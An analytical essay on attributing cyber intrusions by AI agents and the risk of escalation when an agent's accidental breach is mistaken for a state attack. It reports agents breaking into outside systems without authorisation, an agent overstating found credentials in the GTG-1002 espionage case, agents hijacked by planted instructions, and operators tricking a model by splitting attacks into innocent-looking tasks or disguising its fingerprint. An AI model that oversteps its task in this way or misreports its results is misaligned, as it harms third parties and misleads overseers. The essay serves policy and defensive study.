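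Comparing an attack with the habits of known groups may lose the most value as evidence. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) examines whether AI agents can reproduce the recorded techniques of particular state-linked groups, and argues that attribution could become much harder as real attackers adopt agents. This is partly because agents can imitate a chosen group, and partly because an agent uses the same tools whichever group it imitates, so different attackers start to look alike. A match with a known Russian group would then be weaker evidence of who sent the agent than the same match would have been ten years ago.

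All of this evidence also lasts only a limited time. TechRadar's contributor says logs are typically kept for 90 days. OpenAI's email reached Australia only about a week before a 90-day period would have run out. The contributor also says Google took about four months to confirm that its model had breached three companies in May, so a victim that kept logs for 90 days would have had none left to compare with Google's version.

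### Recognising the model

The victim may be able to identify the attacking model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to do this using only the traces an agent leaves on the machine it attacks. They also tried to identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offered credentials an attacker would want. To get them, an agent had to do something revealing, such as name its model or write a short record of a change it was requesting. The researchers accepted a declared name if it passed some basic checks. Otherwise, they compared the agent's writing with samples from known models, which differ in wording, organisation and the details they include. They score each requirement by how well it separates one agent from another, from 0, where every agent responds in the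 same way, to 1, where responses never overlap and a single response is enough to tell agents apart.

Harnesses leave different clues. Some mask passwords before the model reads them, so an agent's attempt to log in with a masked password is a clue to which harness it uses. The time a harness waits for a slow command is another.

The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time, and the right harness from four in 92 per cent of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the names became useless as evidence, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. The researchers also describe an earlier system, Trace, which identified the correct model family in 98 per cent of sessions, though in an easier test with seven models and one scenario.

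These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Somebody has to install the decoys beforehand, and a public statistics portal is unlikely to have any. The writing comparison returns the closest match among the models in its reference set, so it would misidentify a government's private model as another one. An attacker can also disguise the writing. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), Kurian, Holland and Oesch had a second model rephrase the first one's output, which made identification less accurate while preserving the quality of the text. A survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), reports that a model's behavioural fingerprint can be disturbed even when nobody tries to disguise it, by factors including randomness in its output, different background instructions and changes to the model over time.

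Even identifying the model with certainty would leave all four explanations possible, though it would tell the victim which company to contact. The country where a model was made is a particularly poor guide to the attacker's nationality. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators identified DeepSeek, a Chinese model, from files that the attacker had exposed by mistake, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models. In the best-known case of state espionage by AI agent, an American company made the model and the suspected state was China.

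### What only the provider can see

A provider's log can record the input, output, time, session and account for each call to a model. Chocron and colleagues stress that if customers run the agent on their own computers, the provider does not see their tools, what those tools did to the outside world, or any software that edits text on its way to the model. A company testing its own agent is both provider and operator, so it can also record the commands and network connections, but it has the most to lose from what it finds.

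The first thing to check is whose account the agent was running on. If the session belongs to the company's own test team, it is unlikely that a criminal or a foreign intelligence service signed up as a customer and ordered the attack. If it belongs to an outside customer, the company can check who paid and what else that customer did. But accounts can be fake or stolen. In October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. According to Lebanon24, the leak affected 1.4 per cent of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Anyone who used those keys would appear in a provider's log as the paying customer, so a victim state that learned only the account name would blame the wrong person.

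The most direct evidence of whether an agent was ordered to attack is the operator's instructions. These are in the agent's log, which the victim cannot see. An operator who asked for public statistics has a good claim to an accident if the agent forced its way past a refusal, but one who named the victim and asked for its passwords does not. The log can also reveal a hijacking, because a planted instruction appears in a web page or document the agent was reading rather than in the operator's instructions.

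Instructions are weaker evidence of whether the operator was a state or a criminal, since a spy and a thief can type the same request. Malicious instructions can also look innocent. An operator can divide an intrusion into small tasks that each look like routine maintenance, or keep the target list in their own software and give the model one target at a time.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text may show that an agent broke into a database because it needed a figure for its report, or because it had just read a planted command. But agents' records and stated reasoning are not always reliable.

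Tool records show which commands the agent ran and when. A provider that has them can match them to the victim's logs to confirm that both cover the same incident. The records may also show what happened to the data afterwards, which can help distinguish an accident from an ordered attack. Data left in a test folder that nobody opened suggests an accident. If someone forwarded the data or used the stolen access again a week later, then someone wanted it, but that could have been either a state or a gang.

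Finally, the provider can compare the incident with other runs of the same task. If an agent with the same harmless instructions repeatedly breaks into systems, it could have done so this time without being ordered to. If it misbehaves only when it reads a particular web page, somebody probably hijacked it through that page. The comparison works badly for rare behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop warned that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

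Whether reruns reproduce an agent's unauthorised behaviour depends on how often that behaviour occurs. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of its 122 runs. If each new run carried the same risk, 30 reruns would show the behaviour at least once about 92 per cent of the time. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. At that rate, 1,000 reruns would produce no incidents about 96 per cent of the time. A foreign government might wrongly take that result as proof that the company was lying about an accident.

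### GTG-1002

One public case has shown how a provider's records can support an attribution to a state. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations.

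Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In its summary of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing to exploit it and, after approval, breaking in. The operator's review took two to ten minutes. A victim's logs would have shown the model's work but not that a person had approved it.

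The human decisions rule out a breach that the agent carried out without instructions. This was harder to establish than it now seems, because the operators had lied to the model. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each seemed legitimate in isolation. An Anthropic employee who read a single session could have mistaken it for an authorised test, so the company had to look across accounts and days to see an espionage campaign.

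Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report does not explain why. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what he took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

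Apart from the usage logs, investigators were already using this evidence a decade earlier. Working hours remained useful, even though an agent can run all night, because a provider's logs also show when people are giving it instructions. Otherwise, the records were most useful for showing that somebody was in charge, and investigators had to use older methods to identify who it was.

Outside experts complained that they could check very little. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that there was not even an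 "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements.

Much of the criticism concerned a separate claim, that the model had done nearly all the work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers were much more measured about the campaign's significance. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic conceded that the model had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A day after publication, it also corrected the request rate in its summary from thousands per second to thousands in total, often several per second. These problems have little bearing on whether China was responsible,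 but the error about speed gives others less reason to trust Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a better question about the attribution. She would have expected a Chinese state group to use a private model, since an American provider was likely to notice it, and she suggested that the group wanted to be seen. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the group wanted the best tool available. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated operators depend on hosted models for that reason. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus", which seems about right on the public evidence.

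Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases, covering activity between December 2025 and August 2026 by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. In one case, a group targeted the Ukrainian government, armed forces and diplomats. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic called the group's methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, which the United States has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This claim of resemblance is weaker than the claim Anthropic made about GTG-1002.

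In all these cases the provider was accusing a customer. If a provider's own test agent broke into a foreign ministry, the provider would use the same sort of records to clear itself, and the ministry would also want proof that nobody had altered them.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Someone has to find the right records before a provider can open them. Chocron and colleagues propose doing this with a canary, a distinctive piece of content placed where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference number in a support message. Once the agent has read it, an authorised body such as the police sends the number and a narrow time window to the provider, which searches its logs for a session containing that number and identifies the account. For operators who strip out or rewrite suspicious text, they use combinations of topic, tone or layout that the agent needs to do its job, so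 removing them would also make the agent less useful.

The method was nearly perfect in tests where the operator was not trying to hide, and an operator whose agent had an accident would not be trying to hide. An existing file might also serve as a canary. The agent in the Medicare portal saw internal file names, and if any of them was unusual enough, OpenAI could in principle have searched for it. But someone in Canberra would have had to notice the intruder and think of asking OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest and does not collude with the operator, which is a large assumption between rival governments.

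Agents could also be required to identify themselves. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that companies and research groups sent to NIST. Many of these commenters want each agent to have a unique, verifiable credential, with defined permissions that can be withdrawn at machine speed. A victim that found such a credential in its logs could contact the operator directly. It would still have to find out whether the operator ordered the attack, lost control of the agent or had the credential stolen. Credentials would help most with companies that have nothing to hide, since a spy would leave them off. Few agents carry credentials so far, so a victim can infer little about who sent an agent that lacks one.

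Both ideas fail with a model that someone runs privately. Several capable models are free to download, and a government or a gang can run one on its own machines without any outside company keeping a record. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. These agents may still leave faint technical traces. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the hardware and software running a model leave small numerical patterns in the text it produces. An investigator with enough of an intruder's text might learn something about the kind of system that produced it, but this would fall far short of identifying the intruder.

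Because of this gap, a careful state can keep its agents out of every provider's logs, while a company that causes an accident with its own model has full records. If every major provider searched its records properly and none recognised the intruder, a deliberate operation would be more likely. A quick denial is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI was for a long time unaware of its own agent's visit to the Medicare portal.

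### A worked example

No single clue settles the question, so an analyst has to combine the evidence with what seemed likely beforehand. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The analyst gives each explanation a prior, its probability before the evidence came in, and estimates its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products for all the explanations gives the posterior, the explanation's probability after the evidence.

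The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the example, a government finds an AI agent in its network and discovers that the agent took only material useful for a test. In ordinary times, the government considers a state-directed operation the most likely cause of such an intrusion. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a government that starts out more suspicious because it is in a crisis with a rival.

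| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Posterior | Prior in a crisis | Posterior in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed breach | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| State-directed operation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Criminal misuse | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Hijacked agent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For the uninstructed breach in ordinary times, multiplying 0.10 by 0.60 gives 0.06. The same multiplication gives 0.025 for a state, 0.015 for a criminal and 0.01 for a hijacker, so the total is 0.11. The probability of an uninstructed breach is therefore 0.06 divided by 0.11, or about 0.55, up from 0.10 and higher than the other three explanations combined.

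In the crisis, the government has the same evidence and reasons just as correctly. A state attack is still the leading explanation, with a probability of 0.44 against 0.18 for an accident. The difference comes entirely from the priors, for which there is very little data. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 episodes of unauthorised action that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Nobody has published a matching count of intrusions by agents that governments or criminals sent, so an analyst cannot say what share of all such intrusions are accidents, and is likely to rely instead on how hostile the rival has been lately.

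Analysts could also dispute the likelihoods. The figure of 0.05 for a state is based on the assumption that a government's agent would rarely confine itself to test material. If the analyst suspected a disguise and raised that figure to 0.30, a state-directed operation would be the most probable explanation even in ordinary times, at about 0.64.

The evidence has a probability of 0.60 after an accident and 0.05 after a state's order, so it is 12 times as likely after an accident. In ordinary times, this raises the odds of an accident rather than a state attack from 1:5 to 12:5. In the crisis, it raises them from 1:29 to only 12:29. Suppose the provider then produced its instructions and logs. If the government thought such records twice as likely after an accident as after a state's order, the odds would rise to 24:29, and a state attack would still be more likely. If it thought them four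 times as likely, the odds would rise to 48:29, and an accident would be more likely.

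## Could mistaking an accident for an attack lead to retaliation?

No government is publicly known to have retaliated for an accidental breach by an AI agent, but it could happen. In the worked example above, a government in a crisis had evidence that favoured an accident and still thought a state attack more likely. What such a government does next depends on what the intruder reached, how long officials can safely wait, and how severe a response they are considering. Retaliation can mean expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions, breaking into the rival's own networks or using military force. International law restricts some of these, but a government that believes it is under attack may think its response is legal.

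### Routes from error to escalation

A state that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's network usually has to break in well beforehand, learn how the network works and secure a way back in. The American military calls this operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, notes that the network's operator often cannot tell such preparation from ordinary spying. The victim might correctly detect preparation and use force first because it fears an attack is close. It might also mistake spying for preparation and strike a state that only wanted information.

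Ben Buchanan made a broader version of this argument in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. According to a review in Lawfare, he argues that states have to break into foreign networks in advance if they want to attack them later. Breaking in also helps them defend themselves, so they do it whenever they can, while treating intrusions into their own networks as threatening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* gives an example of a defensive intrusion from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions, and collected data on their past victims, future targets and tools. A Chinese official who found the Americans there would have had no easy way of knowing that their purpose was defensive. Even if the official guessed correctly, that purpose might not last, since the Modern War Institute's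 *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* points out that intentions can change overnight.

An accidental breach by an AI agent is one more possibility the victim must consider, and it looks much the same as the others. If the agent in the Medicare portal had written its files to a defence ministry's server instead, the ministry's analysts might well have suspected that the files were tools for a later attack.

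The mistake would be most dangerous in systems connected with nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control depends on satellites, radars, computers and communication links, and some of these also serve conventional forces. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, considers how a state fighting a conventional war might wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Its analysts could mistake espionage for sabotage, or blame the enemy for a third party's operation. Malicious software could also spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces may then feel what Acton calls "use-'em-before-you-lose-'em" pressure.

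An agent on a research task is unlikely to reach a launch system. Senior American commanders have told the Senate that the cyber threat to their present nuclear command systems is small, partly because the systems are old and have few outside connections. Modernisation will add connections. A more plausible accident would begin in a peripheral network, such as the office network of a company that maintains missile-warning satellites. The company might quickly discover the intrusion but need days to rule out that the intruder had gone further.

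Automated defences could create a different problem, because they can act before anyone knows the cause. Suppose an agent run by a company in one country strays into a military network in another. The military's defensive software traces the traffic and disables the server it came from. Security software on the other side detects an attack by a foreign military and retaliates. When officials check their logs, each side finds a record of the other attacking, with only a few lines at the start about the original accident. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warned of an exchange like this in proposals from a Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

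The likelihood of retaliation depends on what governments let their software do by itself. Blocking an address or disconnecting a computer does little harm outside the victim's own network. The risk comes from software that is allowed to act on somebody else's machines without a person's approval. There is no public case of two states' automated defences retaliating against each other, and militaries do not publish how much of their response they have automated.

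Finally, leaders reasonably expect hostility in a crisis, because rivals have more reason to attack each other then. But if an accident happens during a crisis, its timing will look like evidence of intent. The United States faced a similar situation in 1998, though it involved teenagers rather than AI agents.

### Solar Sunrise

In October 1997 Iraq expelled American weapons inspectors, and in January 1998 it declared three sites off-limits to inspection. By 6 February American military intervention seemed imminent. The United States was sending some 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that has collected documents on what followed.

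Starting on 1 February, somebody broke into at least 11 unclassified Defense Department systems. Investigators found intrusions or attempted intrusions at air force bases across the United States, at Pearl Harbor and at a Marine Corps base on Okinawa. The investigation was called Solar Sunrise, after the Solaris operating system, because the intruders had exploited a flaw in it. Some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

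The timing, targets and route of the intrusions all seemed to fit an Iraqi attack. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. The FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), a memo to all field offices dated 18 February, recorded that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised "major concerns" at the Defense Department. While the source was unknown, The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed possible culprits ranging from mischievous teenagers to Saddam Hussein, Hamas, North Korea and a Colombian drug cartel.

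Investigators identified the intruders as two 16-year-olds in California, who had been working under the guidance of an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenebaum. Hamre told Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that one of the Californians had explained himself by saying "It's the power, dude". Emirnet was only one of the networks they had passed through.

The investigators traced the intruders by collecting records from the computers they had passed through. Harvard University handed over its system records on 13 February. The owner of another hijacked machine turned off automatic log trimming to preserve the traces. The investigation took about three weeks, with most of the evidence and two of the suspects inside the United States. An investigation of an AI agent whose records are in a rival country would be slower, unless the rival decided to help.

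The Pentagon did not strike Iraq over the intrusions. It set up a crisis team, put staff on 24-hour shifts and protected its machines. Hamre said that after about a week officials were convinced they were "probably" dealing with hackers, though the overseas connection left some doubt. But he said this in March, when he already knew the answer, and the FBI memo suggests that the worry lasted longer. Officials still had a reason to hold back, as they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployment, according to a Washington Post report relayed on 26 February in Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998).

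They could also wait because the intruders had caused no serious damage. The systems they had entered included ones for logistics, administration and accounting, which George Tenet, the CIA director, told the Senate were central to managing and deploying forces. If those systems had failed while marines were on their way to the Gulf, three weeks would have been a long time to spend identifying the culprit. A briefing prepared for the Joint Chiefs of Staff contained a similar lesson from an exercise held the year before, in which national decision-making had been too slow to keep up with the simulated attacks.

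### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 American forces came closer to acting on a mistake, though it was an intelligence error rather than a cyber incident. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

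The report was false. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

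One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and a Defense Department official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account, says there is too little public evidence to show whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash. The crew might have let the Americans search it, and Beijing might have done no more than protest furiously.

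The same thing could happen when attributing a cyber incident. An analyst who has to explain thousands of lines of network logs during a crisis will be tempted to ask a chatbot who was responsible. Once the answer is in the usual format, a commander has no obvious way to see that it started as a chatbot's guess. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and one source said that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Shen Yi, a Chinese scholar of cyberspace governance quoted by Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, also blamed putting speed ahead of checking. His remarks appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper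 that has its own reasons to publicise an American blunder, but his point is fair.

A check stopped the operation shortly before the planned boarding. The officials could look at the underlying intelligence because their own side had collected it. If a foreign company's AI agent caused a breach, the records most worth checking would be abroad.

### The case against alarm

Many scholars of cyber conflict would consider this too pessimistic. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, often during serious disputes, and have seldom responded with force. For their 2019 paper *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that rivals tended to respond in kind or not at all, and rarely escalated. The pattern held in 2017, when the Russian malware NotPetya spread far beyond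 its Ukrainian targets and caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, but no government treated it as a reason for war.

One explanation is that states tacitly agree to keep the contest below armed conflict. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Buchanan's book in which one contributor argues that both sides in practice choose to avoid escalation and that cyberspace lets them compete without it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay suggests in the same roundtable that awareness of the dilemma "may help to disarm it". A government that knows how easily it could misread an intrusion has a reason to check before it acts.

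Experiments support the same conclusion. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which the United States was attacked by cyber means, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the attacks to be similar in magnitude. This suggests that people react to the means of an attack as well as the damage. But the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and a president advised by generals may think differently.

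Schneider studied crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, in which players took the part of national leaders. The players hesitated to use cyberattacks because they feared escalation, yet they responded mildly when they suffered such attacks themselves.

In a later study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the other side's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Players who learned that their nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which is evidence against the pressure that Acton fears. But players who were confident in their own cyber weapon planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Some who feared for their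 command system delegated launch authority in advance or automated it, which would leave less time to discover an accident.

None of the 272 operations is known to have set off a war, which is reassuring about the typical case but much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If each operation had carried an independent 1.1 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. The record therefore makes a risk of, say, 5 per cent per operation very hard to believe, but it cannot show that the risk is far below 1 per cent. Evidence from games is also limited, because the players know that nobody will die.

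### Would the same restraint apply to AI agents?

Much of this restraint should carry over to incidents caused by AI agents. War with a major power is just as damaging whether a person or an AI agent caused the first intrusion, and leaders will look for a way to avoid it if they have time. For most targets, they would. An agent that disrupts a hospital's or a bank's computers could do great harm, but the victim state would lose little by taking a week to find out why it happened. Australia reacted mildly to the Medicare breach, though it never had to work out whose agent was responsible.

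In past cyber incidents caused by people, however, the victim held back after an intrusion, and the attacker had usually held back too, by choosing targets and effects that were unlikely to provoke a war. Only the victim's restraint clearly carries over to incidents caused by AI agents. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its task may not know the tacit limits between two governments, or may give them no weight. A well-informed intelligence service can also work out which of a rival's systems are connected with nuclear command and avoid them, but a company testing an agent on web research or a criminal gang has no reason to know which systems those are.

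The number of incidents may also change. Valeriano and Jensen's 272 operations come to about 16 a year, while the disclosed AI episodes mentioned earlier numbered roughly 30 in four months. The two figures measure different things, since few of the AI episodes are known to have affected a foreign government, and none is known to have affected a rival's military. Still, even a small risk per incident adds up if incidents become common. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 per incident, 100 serious incidents would carry a total risk of about 10 per cent.

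Governments' own agents present a similar problem. A state may send an agent to disable a conventional radar, only for the agent to go on to attack a system that also serves nuclear forces. The state would then have to explain that it had ordered only the attack on the radar. Its rival would be less inclined to believe this than a company's claim that its agent had caused an accident. Cheaper operations would create more opportunities for such mistakes, and operators are worse at predicting how an agent will fail than how ordinary malicious software will.

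The experiments do not establish how leaders would respond to such cases. Kreps and Schneider varied the means of an attack, and the 2023 game varied what players knew about cyber weapons and weaknesses. A useful new experiment would hold the damage constant and vary whether the accused government says its agent acted without orders and whether that government offers evidence.

### How sure should a government be?

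A simple rule makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that the suspected state deliberately attacked. Let W be the cost of striking that state wrongly, and D the cost of delay if the attack is real. A government that retaliates at once is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it waits for better evidence, its expected cost is p × D. Immediate retaliation is the cheaper choice only if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means that

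p > W / (W + D).

If W is 9 and D is 1, the government should be more than 90 per cent sure before it retaliates at once. If D rises to 9, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The units do not matter, because only the ratio of W to D affects the threshold.

The crisis example from the previous section shows how the rule works. The government first put the probability of a state-directed operation at 0.58, then lowered it to 0.44 after weighing the evidence.

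| Cost of striking wrongly (W) | Cost of delay (D) | Threshold | At 0.58, before the evidence | At 0.44, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | Wait | Wait |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | Retaliate | Wait |
| 9 | 18 | 0.33 | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| 90 | 90 | 0.50 | Retaliate | Wait |

When W and D are both 9, the government would retaliate if it acted on its first impression, but wait if it first looked at what the agent had taken. Looking might take a few hours, so a short delay could decide whether the government retaliates. When D is 18, the same evidence is too weak to change the decision.

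The rule also accounts for Lin's observation that leaders want more confidence before a severe response. Expelling a few diplomats by mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, so W is low and a modest probability may be enough. A mistaken missile strike has a very high W. Blocking the intruder's access hardly counts as retaliation, and a government can do it immediately without knowing who is responsible, as the Pentagon did in 1998. The government can then decide each day whether to retaliate, with D as the harm from waiting one more day. During Solar Sunrise that harm was low throughout, so waiting was right even while the evidence seemed to point to Iraq.

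Threats to nuclear command raise D because a state that waits for an investigation may lose its ability to respond. If an intruder is about to blind its warning satellites or cut the links to its missile crews, the government may be unable to give orders by the time the investigation ends. It may also have very little time. A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders have to detect it, assess the threat and give any order within that period. No provider could search its records and convince a foreign government of the findings that quickly.

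But W rises too, because a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could end in nuclear war. In the last row of the table, both costs are ten times higher and the threshold is back at 0.5. A threat to nuclear command therefore justifies a quick response only if D rises by more than W does. Leaders who fear losing their forces may see the cost of waiting more vividly than the cost of being wrong. A state can reduce D in advance by keeping some forces and communication links beyond the reach of any single intrusion, for example by having missile submarines at sea and a separate way to contact them.

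## Could a real attacker pass an attack off as an accident?

A state that ordered an attack could claim that an AI agent had acted without instructions, and other governments might believe it. The claim is easy to make, and although it would have sounded absurd a few years ago, it is plausible now that several companies have admitted that their agents broke into outside systems. A victim that holds back in case the intrusion was an accident may give a real attacker time to finish, or let the attack go unanswered.

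A claim that an attack was an accident can be plausible even when the agent is a weapon. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* considers future agents that could run entire operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months. Their operators might lose control of them because of design flaws, sabotage by an adversary, or unexpected interactions between agents. The agents best at defeating a victim's defences would probably also be the hardest for their owners to switch off. A government could therefore admit that it launched an agent but claim, sometimes truthfully, that it never ordered the attack on a particular target.

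### Three ways to deceive the victim

An attacking state could admit that the agent came from its territory but falsely deny ordering the attack and call it an accident. It might describe the intrusion as a company's failed test, and a cooperative company could support this story. Tracing the agent's server would not expose the lie, because the state has already admitted where the agent came from.

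**An agent that the state can disown.** The government has a contractor or a criminal gang run the agent, perhaps with a downloaded model on rented servers, and denies knowing about it. The Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that when states, their proxies and criminals all use the same general-purpose tools, investigators struggle to tell them apart. The state's denial also becomes harder to disprove over time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect runaway agents, finds that investigators can trace an agent's origin at first, but that this becomes harder once the agent has acquired its own infrastructure.

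In a false flag attack, a third party makes the intrusion look like the work of another country's agent. It could use a model from that country, write its instructions in the local language, or hijack an agent that a company there already runs. The accused government may be unable to deny the charge confidently, since even the companies that run the agents can take weeks to find out what the agents did.

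An attacker could frame China this way with little forgery. In summer 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a tool for automating cyber defence that hackers adapted for attacks. Intruders later used it to breach networks at several American agencies, including some used by the CIA and the FBI. According to Dnews, a Greek news site relaying a New York Times report, the use of Artex was one of the early signs pointing to hackers linked to China. American officials have since grown more confident of that, and they may well be right. But anyone who gets hold of Artex can use it, so its presence alone is weak evidence of a link to China.

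### Forged evidence: Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, destructive malware hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky analysts examined an infected server in a local hotel and published their findings on Securelist, the company's research blog. The component that erased files resembled earlier programs by Lazarus, a hacking group that investigators link to North Korea.

The strongest link between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in most of the programs they build. It lists the tools that built the program and how many components each contributed. Two programs with the same header were probably built in the same environment, and the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a Lazarus program.

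Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says the match at first led the company's researchers to suspect Lazarus, while the Securelist account says they sensed a false flag from the beginning. When they checked whether the header fitted the program that contained it, they found that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces and referred to a Windows file that did not exist when version 6 came out.

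The researchers also found another copy of the eraser, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on 9 February. If its timestamp is genuine, the attackers built it less than two hours after they struck the Pyeongchang hotels. Unlike the other version, it didn't wait 60 minutes before shutting down a computer. Its header also appeared to be authentic, apparently because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

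This removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who was responsible. Kaspersky called that an open question but noted that the attackers had used some of the same online services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. SecurityWeek reported that another security company, Intezer, had found links to China. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

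An attacker who plants false evidence can succeed even if nobody accepts the false culprit. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) pointed out that planted evidence can also undermine confidence in security researchers' findings. That doubt may be enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid punishment.

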